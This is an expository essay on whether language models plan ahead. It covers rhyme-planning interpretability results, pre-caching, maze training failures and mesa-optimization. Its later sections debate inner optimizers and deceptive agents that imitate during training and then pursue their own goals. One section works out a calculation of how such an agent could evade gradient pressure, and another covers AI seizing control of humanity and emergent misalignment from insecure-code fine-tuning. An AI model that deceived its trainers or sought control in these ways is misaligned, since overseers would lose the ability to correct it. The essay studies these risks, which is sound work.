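Ordinary writing rarely has one right continuation, so planning is harder to detect in text than in chess. It is easier to detect in rhyming couplets, because the end of the first line restricts how the second can end. A writer who ignores this until the last word may find that no rhyme makes sense there. Several research groups have used couplets to test whether a language model chooses an ending before it writes the line.

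### A rabbit at the end of the line

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out when it had arrived at "rabbit", they trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and each tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a rhyme sound or a particular word. The researchers traced backward from the output "rabbit" to see which features had contributed to it. Important features representing "rabbit" and another candidate, "habit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

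The researchers then interfered with these features. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that suppressing "rabbit" made the model much more likely to end on another rhyme, with lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison "like a" also disappeared, so the features had shaped the words before the ending as well as the ending itself. The researchers could also insert a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem and which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". According to Jacopin's summary in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time in a random sample of 25 poems. When the researchers tried the intervention at each position of the carrot poem, it had an effect only at the line break.

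Having two candidates active at once is a step towards search, but the experiments don't show the model working out where each candidate would lead before it picks one. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Anthropic also trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to be an assistant after it learned to predict text, so the poem can't show whether learning to predict text alone is enough to produce this behavior.

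### Couplets from base models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 openly available models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, including base models and versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. They averaged a model's activations at the end of many first lines that rhyme with "pain", did the same for lines that rhyme with "sick", and took the difference. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token, a technique called steering, should push the next line from one rhyme towards the other. They used this method instead of transcoders, which take a lot of computing power to train.

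Models steered towards a new rhyme produced it about as often as they normally rhymed correctly, except for a few that rhymed poorly to begin with. The rest of the line often changed too. After a first line ending in "wing", the model Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

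A changed ending is weak evidence of planning here, because steering at the last word of the first line is much like replacing that word. A model that looked back for a rhyme only when it needed one would also change its ending. Maar and colleagues therefore deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model finish what remained. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict, although the remaining text no longer required a rhyme. The intended rhyme had apparently influenced the words before it. This could partly reflect subject matter, since first lines that end in "night" may lead to second lines about darkness. But the result was about as strong for second lines written under steering, whose first lines had been written for a different rhyme.

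The base models showed the same effects as the further-trained ones, but more weakly. Training on prediction alone can therefore produce some preparation for a rhyme, and further training seems to strengthen it.

Models differ in where this preparation happens. Steering at the line break, where Claude's candidates had appeared, worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both their base and further-trained versions. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports a similar result from other methods, though it doesn't specify which versions of the models were used. In the largest models of three families, a probe that read the activations at the line break could often predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem that rhymed differently. Up to 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, but almost none did in Qwen3 models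 with up to 32 billion parameters or Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion. The Qwen3 and Llama 3 models had information about the rhyme at the line break but used the last word of the first line instead.

In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads, which copy information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Replacing these heads' contributions switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, nearly as many as replacing everything. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate varied a lot between them.

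Jacopin looked for Claude's mechanism in four small base models, with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters, and did not find it. Inserting a rhyme word's feature at the line break strongly affected the first word of the next line instead of the rhyme. In one set of 720 lines by Gemma 2 2B, the inserted word came first in 703, as in "Around the beach he soon found out," and the rhyme at the end did not change. Jacopin then worked without the transcoder, replacing all of the same model's activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed in one rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin treats these results as a limit on where the mechanism occurs, not a refutation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than these models.

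### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that researchers use the word "planning" too loosely. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to produce both that word and earlier words that make the later word fit. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and that representation may later produce the answer. But the representation may play no part in producing the "is" in between, which would follow whatever the capital was.

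The choice between "a" and "an" meets both conditions. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to anticipate "accountant" before it writes the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, all trained further to follow instructions. The smallest two always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Its features for the coming noun were already active, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making these features five times as strong often corrected the mistake.

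Small models failed even though they could work out the later word. In a similar test about counting animals, they wrote that there "are 1 dog", giving the right number after the wrong verb. They could do the subtraction, but not in time to choose the verb. The base versions of the Qwen3 models did slightly better than the further-trained versions at choosing articles and much worse at choosing "is" over "are". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task is closer to the text that base models learn from, whereas the counting task benefits from later training in mathematics.

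The same models planned very little when they wrote couplets, typically writing most of the second line without preparing for its end. Near the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line directed attention back to the first line, which retrieved the rhyme sound for the last word. Steering changed the rhyme in about 40% of the larger models' lines, but the middle of a steered line did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. Maar and colleagues report more planning in models of similar size, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether a changed line helped the model while they were still steering it, whereas Maar and colleagues removed the first line.

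Training on recorded text can produce such anticipation even though the network cannot influence that text. A person who writes "an" usually has the next word in mind, and a poet may write "like a" because they plan to follow it with "rabbit". Anticipating the later word therefore helps the network predict the earlier one, which lowers its training loss. When the network generates text, its anticipation affects which words it writes, so a forecast of someone else's plan works like the network's own plan.

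The pressure to anticipate is fairly weak, though. If the network fails to predict "an" during training, the training text supplies it anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. A model that learns by reinforcement from text it has generated itself has to continue from the words it chose earlier, even if they were poor choices. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such training may encourage planning more strongly, which would make base models a poor guide to the systems that developers release.

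### Preparing for later words, or helping them by accident

A model's activations can contain information about later words for two reasons. Suppose a text lists the prices of several items and then gives the total. A network could keep a running total as it reads, although the total doesn't help it predict the next item. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. They use "breadcrumbs" for information that the network computes because it helps predict the next word, but that also helps with later words. For example, a network that reads "the rabbit ran into the" might work out that the sentence is about an animal outdoors to predict the next word, and the same information could help three words later.

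Ordinary training can produce both breadcrumbs and pre-caching. When a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, predicts a token, its attention heads read activations from earlier positions. The penalty for a bad prediction therefore depends partly on what the network computed at those positions, and training adjusts that earlier computation as well as the current one. Wu and colleagues blocked the adjustment to earlier positions, so that each position learned only to predict its own next token. They called this myopic training. It can still produce breadcrumbs but doesn't reward pre-caching, so the difference in loss between ordinary and myopic training measures how much pre-caching helps.

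The researchers first built an artificial task in which pre-caching, or computing information before it is needed, should help a lot. The network reads a sequence of random numbers. At most positions it only has to repeat the current number, but at some it has to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and give the sum. This is easy if the network computed the function for each number as it arrived, and very hard if it has to compute all ten values at once. An ordinary two-layer network learned to compute them in advance. When 30% of positions asked for a sum, its scaled error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic network and 1.26 for one that always answers zero. It pre-cached even when only 1% of positions asked for a sum, although any given value then had a 90% chance of never being needed.

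On real text, by contrast, a small model gained little from preparing for later words. Wu and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters from scratch, purely to predict text. The average loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, which removes the incentive to prepare for later words. A network that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. In the Pythia models, which are also pure predictors, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. However, these experiments used passages of only 64 tokens, so they could not detect preparation for anything further away, such as the end of a story.

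Later work also suggests that most look-ahead in ordinary text is accidental. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined which features of Gemma 2 help to forecast tokens up to five places beyond the next one. Features that training had shaped for later use contributed less than those it had shaped for the immediate prediction. Ma and Rui trained probes on passages from general text and found that, eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token is. In couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens ahead on average, the probes did far better. Models seem to prepare for later tokens where doing so improves their predictions, and in most text it doesn't help much.

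Probes can also detect information that hardly affects what a model writes. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story by introducing a new animal. For some models, probes could often predict from the prompt which of four animals would appear. But when the researchers replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to another animal, the models introduced that other animal less than 10% of the time.

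### A path that training fails to find

Text can also reward planning without the network learning to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrate this with a simple kind of maze, in which several separate paths lead outwards from one starting point:

5 → 12 → 3 → 40

5 → 8 → 27 → 16

5 → 31 → 9 → 22

The network receives the links in random order, such as "27 → 16" and "5 → 31", along with the start, 5, and a goal, here 16. It has to write the path from start to goal, "5, 8, 27, 16". It could follow every path out from 5 to see which one reaches 16, but working backward from the goal is easier, since only one link leads into 16 and only one into 27. Either way, the network has to find the whole path before it can write the 8.

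During training, the network is given all the correct steps so far when it predicts the next one. To predict 27, it only needs to find the one link that starts at 8, and it can predict 16 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the network has learned this trick, only the first step after the start is still difficult. The later steps no longer teach it anything about the path as a whole, and the first step alone gives it too little guidance to discover the method. When the network later has to find a path by itself, it picks one of the three exits at random and follows that path perfectly, so it usually ends up in the wrong place.

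Transformers and Mamba networks, which have a different design, both failed completely when trained on this task, even on new mazes of the same size and shape as those in training. Training the networks to predict several future tokens without seeing the correct earlier ones solved the problem in some settings, which suggests that the networks could do the task and that the original training method caused the failure.

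Finding the path does lower the loss. With three exits, a network that guesses has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, at the first step, while one that works backward from the goal has almost none. The 2016 argument moved quickly from what a good predictor would have to do to what training would produce, but in the maze, training stops at a worse predictor that doesn't search. Human records that leave out false starts have the same structure as the maze. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect similar trouble with stories, where the ending may determine what has to happen at the start.

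Some models avoid this failure. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) studied small models trained on artificial tasks. When the text came from a formal grammar, a model's computations before writing mostly concerned the next few tokens. In a path-finding task, they contained considerable information about much later steps, even when the model had learned only by predicting the next token.

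### Fixed layers and written steps

A language model sends each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it has to make its next prediction. Kambhampati and colleagues, whom Maar and colleagues cite, argue that a system that spends the same time on every token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own, because a hard search takes longer than an easy one.

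A fixed number of layers can still carry out a fairly large search if the network works on many parts of the problem at once. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers to find connections in a graph, a set of points joined by links, and they learned to do so when given the right mix of training examples. For each point, the network keeps a set of the other points reachable from it, and each layer enlarges all of these sets at the same time. If each set covers everything within four links, combining it with the sets of all the points it contains can extend it to everything within eight. The reach of such a search can therefore grow exponentially with the number of layers. If the distance doubled at every layer, ten layers could cover about 1,000 links.

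But the networks struggled more to learn to search as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not help. Even when it works, this method only finds which nodes are connected. Unlike a planner, it doesn't evaluate the results or rank one destination above another.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit on how many operations a network can perform in sequence. Within a single pass, the last layer's output cannot return to the first layer, but once the network writes a token, the next pass takes it as input and can continue from there. A network with 16 layers that writes 100 intermediate tokens goes through 1,600 layers in sequence, and it can write more for a harder problem. The network still has to learn to use these extra steps. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* found that writing out the search did not overcome the difficulty with larger graphs.

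Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tried to teach the skill directly by training a language model from scratch on written searches. They used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 20 and the target is 95, a record might contain 20 + 8 = 28, 28 × 3 = 84 and 84 + 5 = 89, then a note that this is wrong, then a fresh start with 20 × 5 = 100, 100 − 8 = 92 and 92 + 3 = 95. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), search programs generated 500,000 such records, and only 57% of them reached a correct solution.

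The model trained on these records, including their dead ends and failures, searched 25% more accurately than a model trained only on the best solutions. This fits the maze experiment, because a full record gives the network an example of each choice that a polished solution leaves out. As with the written-out factoring, the model learned through imitation alone to search in steps that people can read.

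*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that a record of an exhaustive search can be longer than the text a model can take in. Gandhi and colleagues therefore used programs that search selectively, which produce shorter records but find fewer solutions. They also report that their models could then improve themselves, and that afterward the models no longer simply imitated the programs that wrote the records.

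### Fitting a line inside the network

A predictor can also learn an optimization procedure that has nothing to do with choosing actions. Suppose a network reads pairs of numbers that follow a hidden rule, such as (1, 2) and (2, 4), and has to predict what goes with 3. It could assume that the second number is w times the first and look for the w with the smallest total squared error. Gradient descent, the method by which developers train networks, does this in small steps. If η is the step size, each step changes w to

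w + η Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the numbers in each pair. With η = 0.1 and w = 0 at the start, the first three steps give w = 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The prediction for 3 is therefore 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and it approaches 6.

A simple attention layer can carry out such a step. Starting from w = 0, the prediction for a new number x after one step is η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ x). The layer can compute this by weighting each earlier yᵢ by the product xᵢ x and adding up the results. Further layers can perform further steps. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues worked out how to set a transformer's parameters to do this, and found strong evidence that small transformers trained on such tasks learn the same solution. Deeper transformers learned a faster variant of gradient descent.

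Their follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), studied networks that predict the next item in a sequence. It compared them with a hand-written procedure that takes six steps to put an internal fitting problem into a more convenient form, then solves it with one step of gradient descent. Probes detected the expected intermediate results in the trained networks' activations, more clearly with each layer.

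Researchers disagree about which procedure the networks learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which also uses how the slope of the error changes and so needs fewer steps than gradient descent. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a certain condition on the data, training makes a one-layer linear transformer perform exactly one step of gradient descent. The network recovers the true rule behind the data only under a stricter condition. All of this work uses small or simplified networks and artificial data, so it shows what training on prediction can produce, but not how much of this happens in models that learn from human writing.

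The name "mesa-optimization" links these results to the worry about inner optimizers, and the networks do contain a learned procedure that minimizes the error on pairs the network has already read. The procedure can change only its own estimate, w, and once w fits those pairs, it cannot reduce the error further. It cannot interfere with a person or acquire more computers, and doing so would not improve the fit.

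A system can fit numbers to a context without pursuing an outcome in the world, which requires choosing between actions by predicting their results and ranking some results above others. A network that predicts a person's plans may need to model the person's possible actions and their consequences, and it has to represent the person's preferences in some way.

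## Whose goals the search inside a predictor serves

Suppose a network learns to predict what a city planner writes while designing a bus timetable, and it searches internally as it predicts. It might try several routes and keep the one with the shortest waiting times, because the planner works that way. It might also try guesses about the planner, such as that the planner likes round numbers or starts from last year's timetable, and keep the guess that best fits the text so far. Or part of the network might search for ways to bring about something unrelated to buses or prediction, and produce the planner's words only while doing so helps.

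When the network searches for routes to the planner's goal, the search is about as safe as the planner, if the network has that goal right. A search for the best guess about the planner is harmless as long as it ends with a prediction. Critics of imitation worry most about a search that serves an unrelated goal, because nobody chose that goal and accurate predictions would not reveal it.

### Upstream and downstream optimization

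In a 2022 online discussion of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, Christiano distinguished between optimization that is downstream of imitation and optimization that is upstream of it. It is downstream if the network optimizes because it is copying someone who does, as when it compares bus routes. It is upstream if optimization inside the network produces the imitation. The search for the best guess about the planner is upstream, and so is an agent that imitates as a means to an unrelated goal. Christiano expected most real systems to fall between the two extremes.

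Christiano thought that the language models of the time looked like the downstream kind. It was much easier to get them to optimize by having them imitate a person who was optimizing than by giving them a text that they could continue correctly only by solving a hard problem. For instance, such a model would factor a large number better by writing out the divisions one at a time, as a person would, than by producing the factors at once. He counted each stronger model that fitted this pattern as weak evidence that upstream optimization would arrive later than critics expected.

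His test indicates where a model's strongest problem-solving comes from, but it can't rule out a weaker search upstream. Karvonen's chess model estimated the players' skill and could play better than it normally did. Something in it apparently adjusted how well it played to match the players it was predicting, though nobody has shown that this involved search.

A network trained to predict a person might search for an accurate prediction or for a way to achieve the person's goal. Some participants found this distinction unhelpful, since a network that imitates an optimizer is an optimizer too, but it matters when the two searches give different results. If the planner always forgets the school holidays, a network that searches for an accurate prediction will produce a timetable that ignores them. A network that has learned the planner's goal without the planner's habits will account for the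 holidays, and its timetable will be better for passengers but less accurate as a prediction.

One participant argued that larger models would eventually move from downstream to upstream optimization, because a faithful model of a human brain takes a very long description, while a clever enough reasoner could work out human habits from their causes in evolution and culture. For example, a network could learn when each person uses deduction, analogy or memory, but it might be simpler to search through those methods each time for the one that best fits the context. Another participant replied that a network has limited computing power for each prediction, so a method with a short description may still be too slow to run. The first participant couldn't name a task that would mark the change, which makes the argument hard to test.

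Downstream search has its own risks. Yudkowsky has accepted that an exact imitation of a person would be as well aligned as that person, but it is unclear whom anyone should trust enough to copy and run at many times human speed. Real imitations are also inexact, and a small error in copying the planner's goal matters more if the network is better than the planner at pursuing it.

### Evolution and the four safeguards

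Arbital's *Optimization daemons* is the classic statement of the fear that the search will serve an unrelated goal. In its account of human evolution, people's goals at first correlated reliably with having descendants, which is why natural selection favored the brains that had those goals. Then people began to share ideas, their abilities grew very quickly, and their goals stopped tracking the replication of their genes. The page describes a similar hypothetical case inside an AI, where an optimizer emerges from a heavily optimized component and takes over to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of free memory.

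The analogy to evolution shows that one optimization process can produce another with different goals. It is much weaker evidence about how often prediction training does so, because the two processes differ. Natural selection could only favor organisms that left more descendants, and early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to turn into a motive. Prediction training compares every output with a recorded answer, and the records are full of the human aims that the network is supposed to reproduce.

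The Arbital page lists four safeguards, at least one of which should be in place wherever anyone applies optimization pressure. Developers could know that the pressure is too weak to create a daemon. According to the page, it was probably too weak in all systems at the time of writing, though nobody could be sure. Developers could also optimize something too limited to contain a daemon, such as a three-layer network without loops and with less than a trillion neurons. An AI able to create other reasoning systems could understand the danger well enough not to create any. Alternatively, it could create only systems that share all its goals and safety properties, including obedience to the same shutdown button.

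The limit on the network's size and design is no longer much of a safeguard. Leela learned to look several moves ahead with 15 layers, and a language model that reads its own output has a loop. The dispute is over whether the pressure of prediction training is too weak to produce a planner. Imitation comes closest to Arbital's last safeguard, because if the network copied a person's goals and scruples, a downstream planner would have them too.

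Evan Hubinger and four co-authors restated the worry for machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). In a 2021 interview with Hubinger, the podcast AXRP introduced the worry as a question about learned models that themselves optimize to perform well. Developers select a model by how well it scores on their goal, but a model can score well while it pursues another goal that leads to the same behavior in training.

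In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant thought that modeling people slightly increases this risk. They reasoned that people are agents, so a system that models them is more likely to develop parts that resemble agents. Predicting someone who reasons about consequences can turn into a search through a space of possible models, and that space contains other reasoners of the same kind.

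They were more concerned about what a faulty system could do with its knowledge of people. If a programming error made a system maximize something without limit, they would prefer an abstract goal, such as solving puzzles, because a goal connected to human preferences could go wrong in worse ways, for example if the error reversed its sign. A good psychological model would also help the system find the mistakes people are likely to make. An imitator needs such a model, so it can't avoid this risk by knowing less about people.

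### The part that directs attention

Cohen and Hutter took several stories about how an imitator might cause extinction, rewrote each as a numbered argument, and tried to find the step that fails.

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, like Taylor's in 2016, starts from the claim that a good predictor has to choose its own thoughts. In Cohen and Hutter's version, those choices must serve the goal of accurate prediction. The argument continues that most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and all its resources, and that the part of the network that directs attention will recognize this and try to take control.

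Cohen and Hutter note that this step is most plausible for long-term goals, and that accurate prediction is a short-term one. Their point is stronger than they make it, because a network with 16 layers has to finish its prediction after 16 layers. Any computers it acquired next month would arrive too late to help. The loss also scores each prediction separately, so training doesn't reward the part that directs attention for improving next month's predictions.

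Their main reply concerns the model this part would need of what happens when it directs attention one way or another. In the simpler model, its choices affect only the computation that produces the current prediction, while a more complicated model adds effects on the world outside the computer. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because none of its choices has ever had a visible effect outside before the computation finished. A learner that prefers simple explanations will therefore settle on the simpler model, in which controlling humanity is not an available action.

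Cohen and Hutter argue that a network can model the Earth well enough to predict people without being able to compare the effects of its own possible choices. This answers the objection that the Earth includes the computer the network runs on, so the network's knowledge might already cover those effects. A model of the Earth contains only what actually happens there, but choosing requires comparing the action one will take with actions one won't. To work out what would happen after a different choice, the network would have to find the right computer in its model and change that computer's state. Doing so takes additional machinery, which has never helped the network predict anything.

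They also consider unintended physical effects, such as a computation that makes the hardware operate outside its specifications. Engineers design computers to prevent this, so it is unlikely to happen by accident. A planner also has no reason to try it a first time if it doesn't represent the outside world as something it can change.

This reply works well for a network that learns from fixed records, but less well once the network's outputs affect what it later reads. When a person replies to a language model, the model reads a reply that its own output influenced. If developers retrain the model on such conversations, connecting its outputs to events outside the computer starts to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter also don't estimate how much a network needs to make this connection, and a network trained on a lot of text about computers and machine learning already has most of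 it. Even so, the connection would only allow the network to represent control over people as a possibility, and the network would still need a goal that such control would serve.

### A plan that nobody carries out

Yudkowsky argued more briefly in 2023 that if a system can simulate a person who reasons from ends to means, the ability to reason that way must exist somewhere inside the system. Cohen and Hutter further conclude that a subroutine with this ability will probably discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and therefore do it.

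Cohen and Hutter accept that a predictor of people contains an ability to plan, but they distinguish human planning from ideal planning. People plan fairly well and a bit lazily, whereas an ideal planner would consider every available resource, including the rest of the planet. The predictor needs to reproduce the human version, and Cohen and Hutter see no reason why simulating the ideal version would help it predict anything on Earth.

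Their more basic objection is that a planning subroutine only computes. It takes in a goal, a list of available actions and a description of their effects, and it returns a plan. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money. The subroutine might return a very good list of keystrokes, but producing that list changes only some values in the predictor's memory. No computers will appear until something types the keystrokes.

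A subroutine could affect the world directly if the predictor used it to plan with values in the predictor's memory as the available actions. But the subroutine exists because it helps to simulate people, and people do not plan by writing values into a predictor's memory, so simulating them would never involve using it that way.

In the forgotten chess puzzles, Leela represented a winning line of play, but its later layers produced a different move. This supports the distinction between having a plan and acting on it.

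Imitation supplies part of the missing step, however. If the predictor predicts that an engineer will send certain emails, a program that acts on its predictions will send them. The program then carries out a plan made inside the predictor, but only because the plan passed as the engineer's. Cohen and Hutter's reply therefore refutes the claim that a planning subroutine will break out and pursue its own ends, but it doesn't rule out a plan that serves a slightly wrong version of the engineer's goal, as in Taylor's 2016 example.

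### Optimal action as the simpler guess

Krueger's 2019 argument concerns such a wrong version. Accomplishing a task optimally is often a simpler idea than accomplishing it as a human would, because human limits and quirks take extra description. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument this way: at some point, "do this optimally" will be a network's simplest explanation for some of the human actions in its data. They argue that the network will then act optimally in similar situations, which typically involves taking control of humanity to make sure of the result.

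Cohen and Hutter first reply that a predictor has to account for all its data at once. Suppose everyone happened to act optimally in a few kinds of situation, so that their actions there look the same as a perfect planner's. The network has still learned how people act from the other records. A model in which people act like people except in situations A, B and C, where they are perfect planners, is longer than one without the exceptions. This reply wouldn't apply to a set of records that contained only optimal actions, but people can't generally recognize which actions are optimal, so nobody would know how to assemble such a set.

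They also deny that any human action looks optimal in the required sense. People may agonize over the wording of a paper for hours, or spend decades making computer chips smaller, but they don't first take over the world to make sure they succeed. They say Krueger uses one idea of competence to compare the records with optimal behavior and another to predict what the machine will do.

In the chess experiments, adding ordinary search to Maia, without human limits, lowered its prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. A network that learned to plan like a player but without the player's limits would predict less accurately on almost every move, and training would correct it.

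But planning can be dangerous without being optimal. If three steps of planning are enough to solve every problem in the records, a network that plans 30 steps ahead will go unnoticed, just like the one with the wrong factoring goal.

Cohen and Hutter discuss a related worry, which they don't attribute to Krueger, that a messy learning system might learn the wrong explanation if it differs from the right one by only a small edit. They reply that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, regardless of how similar they are to each other. If a small change would make the network predict better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably find it. This is true when the records distinguish the explanations. Otherwise, the network's design and the course of its training determine which one it learns, and a preference for shorter descriptions might favor the planner without the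 limit.

They identify a limit to this reply in their later work on reward training. Even an ideal predictor gives some probability to a program that imitates a person only until something unprecedented happens.

### An agent that imitates only during training

Hubinger and colleagues described the best-known scenario in which the search serves a goal unrelated to prediction. Cohen and Hutter adapted it to imitation by comparing two networks. One simulates how a person might act and outputs the resulting probabilities. The other contains an agent that has its own goal and controls the output. The agent imitates the person so well during training that training doesn't correct it, and afterwards it acts on its goal. Both networks have the same loss on the records, so developers can't use the loss to tell which one they have.

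The story requires the agent to have a goal that extends beyond the next adjustment of the network's parameters, since otherwise it would gain nothing by waiting. The agent also has to represent itself as part of a program on a computer on Earth, and to know that its outputs during training influence how its parameters change. Finally, it has to expect a later period when its outputs will affect the world and training will no longer correct it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this could happen, but don't claim that training is more likely to produce the deceptive network than the honest one.

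Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples come from reinforcement learning, where a system's actions during training affect what happens next. Hubinger has claimed that the conclusion applies to every kind of machine learning, but Cohen and Hutter reply that examples from one method can only show what is possible for that method.

They next object that the agent would have no reason to form the required beliefs. If it exists at all, it exists because it helps the network predict, and for that purpose it can treat the world as beginning with an input and ending with a prediction. Information flows into the network from outside, but during training the agent never sees any flow back. It also doesn't need a view about which part of the world it is, since existing planning programs work well without one.

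This objection is persuasive for a small network that predicts chess moves, but a large language model is trained on descriptions of how developers train and release language models, so at least the facts the agent needs are available. Further training then teaches the model to speak as an AI system, which makes it more natural for it to apply those facts to itself. Even so, the model would still need a long-term goal, and prediction training does not reward having one, except where the model has to represent people's long-term goals.

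### Whether training would wear the agent away

Cohen and Hutter's last objection is that the agent could not stop training from removing it. To imitate well, the deceptive network must contain a part that works out what a person would do. The agent's only useful work during training is to pass that part's answer to the output, which a connection with a fixed value could also do. They therefore expect training to replace the agent with something simpler, or to use its parameters for work that improves the predictions, such as spotting exceptions.

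The agent can't prevent this by choosing its outputs carefully, because it can only let the imitation through or interfere, and a choice between two options gives it very little control over adjustments to thousands of parameters. If it interferes, the predictions get worse and training changes it. If it doesn't, the next adjustment will still probably change its parameters somewhat, and it has no other action that could cancel the change.

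A small calculation illustrates the argument and its weak point. Suppose the imitating part gives the person's actual next action a probability of 0.7, and the output that the agent would prefer gives it 0.1. If g is the weight that the agent puts on the imitation, the network's probability for the action is

0.7g + 0.1(1 − g) = 0.1 + 0.6g

At g = 0.99 the loss is 0.365 nats, and at g = 1 it is 0.357, so training pushes g upwards. Networks often compute such a weight from an unrestricted number z, with the formula g = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The effect of a small change in z on the loss is then

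−0.6 g(1 − g) / (0.1 + 0.6g)

This approaches zero as g approaches 1, so the more often an agent lets the imitation through in training, the less this source of pressure would change it. An agent that does so almost every time would face almost no such pressure.

Something else would have to wear the agent away. Cohen and Hutter mention one possible cause, the gain from using the agent's parameters for something better. Another is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If each step multiplies a parameter by 0.9999, the parameter shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 100,000 steps, unless it lowers the loss enough for training to keep restoring it. A fixed connection can keep g near 1 with very few parameters, so weight decay would favor it over an agent. How quickly these pressures act depends on the network and the training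 method, and a developer might stop training before they have removed the agent.

Cohen and Hutter are less confident about networks in which the agent and the imitating part share parameters. If only some of the agent's parameters are shared, the argument still applies to the rest. But the agent might lie entirely inside the imitating part. The network would then use the same parameters to predict what a person would do and to select whether to do it, so training could not remove the agent's parameters without damaging the imitation.

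Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to fade even then. They compare it to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a piece of music. If the developers stop training the network on music, it will get worse at naming artists as the shared parameters adapt to pictures. The ability to decide against imitating would likewise decline through lack of use. They say this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and nobody knows how future AI systems will work.

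An agent with its own goal seems more likely to share a planner with the prediction process in a network that predicts people than in one that handles pictures and music. Training regularly uses a planner that helps predict what ambitious people will do. If an agent used that same planner for its own goal, training would maintain its planning ability for as long as the records contained people who plan, and only the part that supplies the agent's own goal would go unused.

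### Learning a character from narrow data

These arguments are about what training might produce, but researchers can also test how changing a model's training data changes its apparent aims. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took language models already trained as helpful assistants and trained them further on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. In this further training, the models learned to predict the recorded answers, as a base model learns to predict text, and were not rewarded for outcomes.

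According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the openly available Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the researchers trained the models on secure code, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational.

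A simple calculation suggests why the educational version made a difference. Suppose a model treats its training examples as the work of either a careful programmer or a malicious one, and starts out 99% sure that the programmer is careful. Suppose also that the careful programmer writes insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. One insecure example raises the probability of malice from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the request asks for insecure code to use in a class, both programmers will write it, so the probability of malice stays at 1%. Real models have more than two characters to choose from, and training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the arithmetic shows how a loss that rewards only accurate prediction can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training data.

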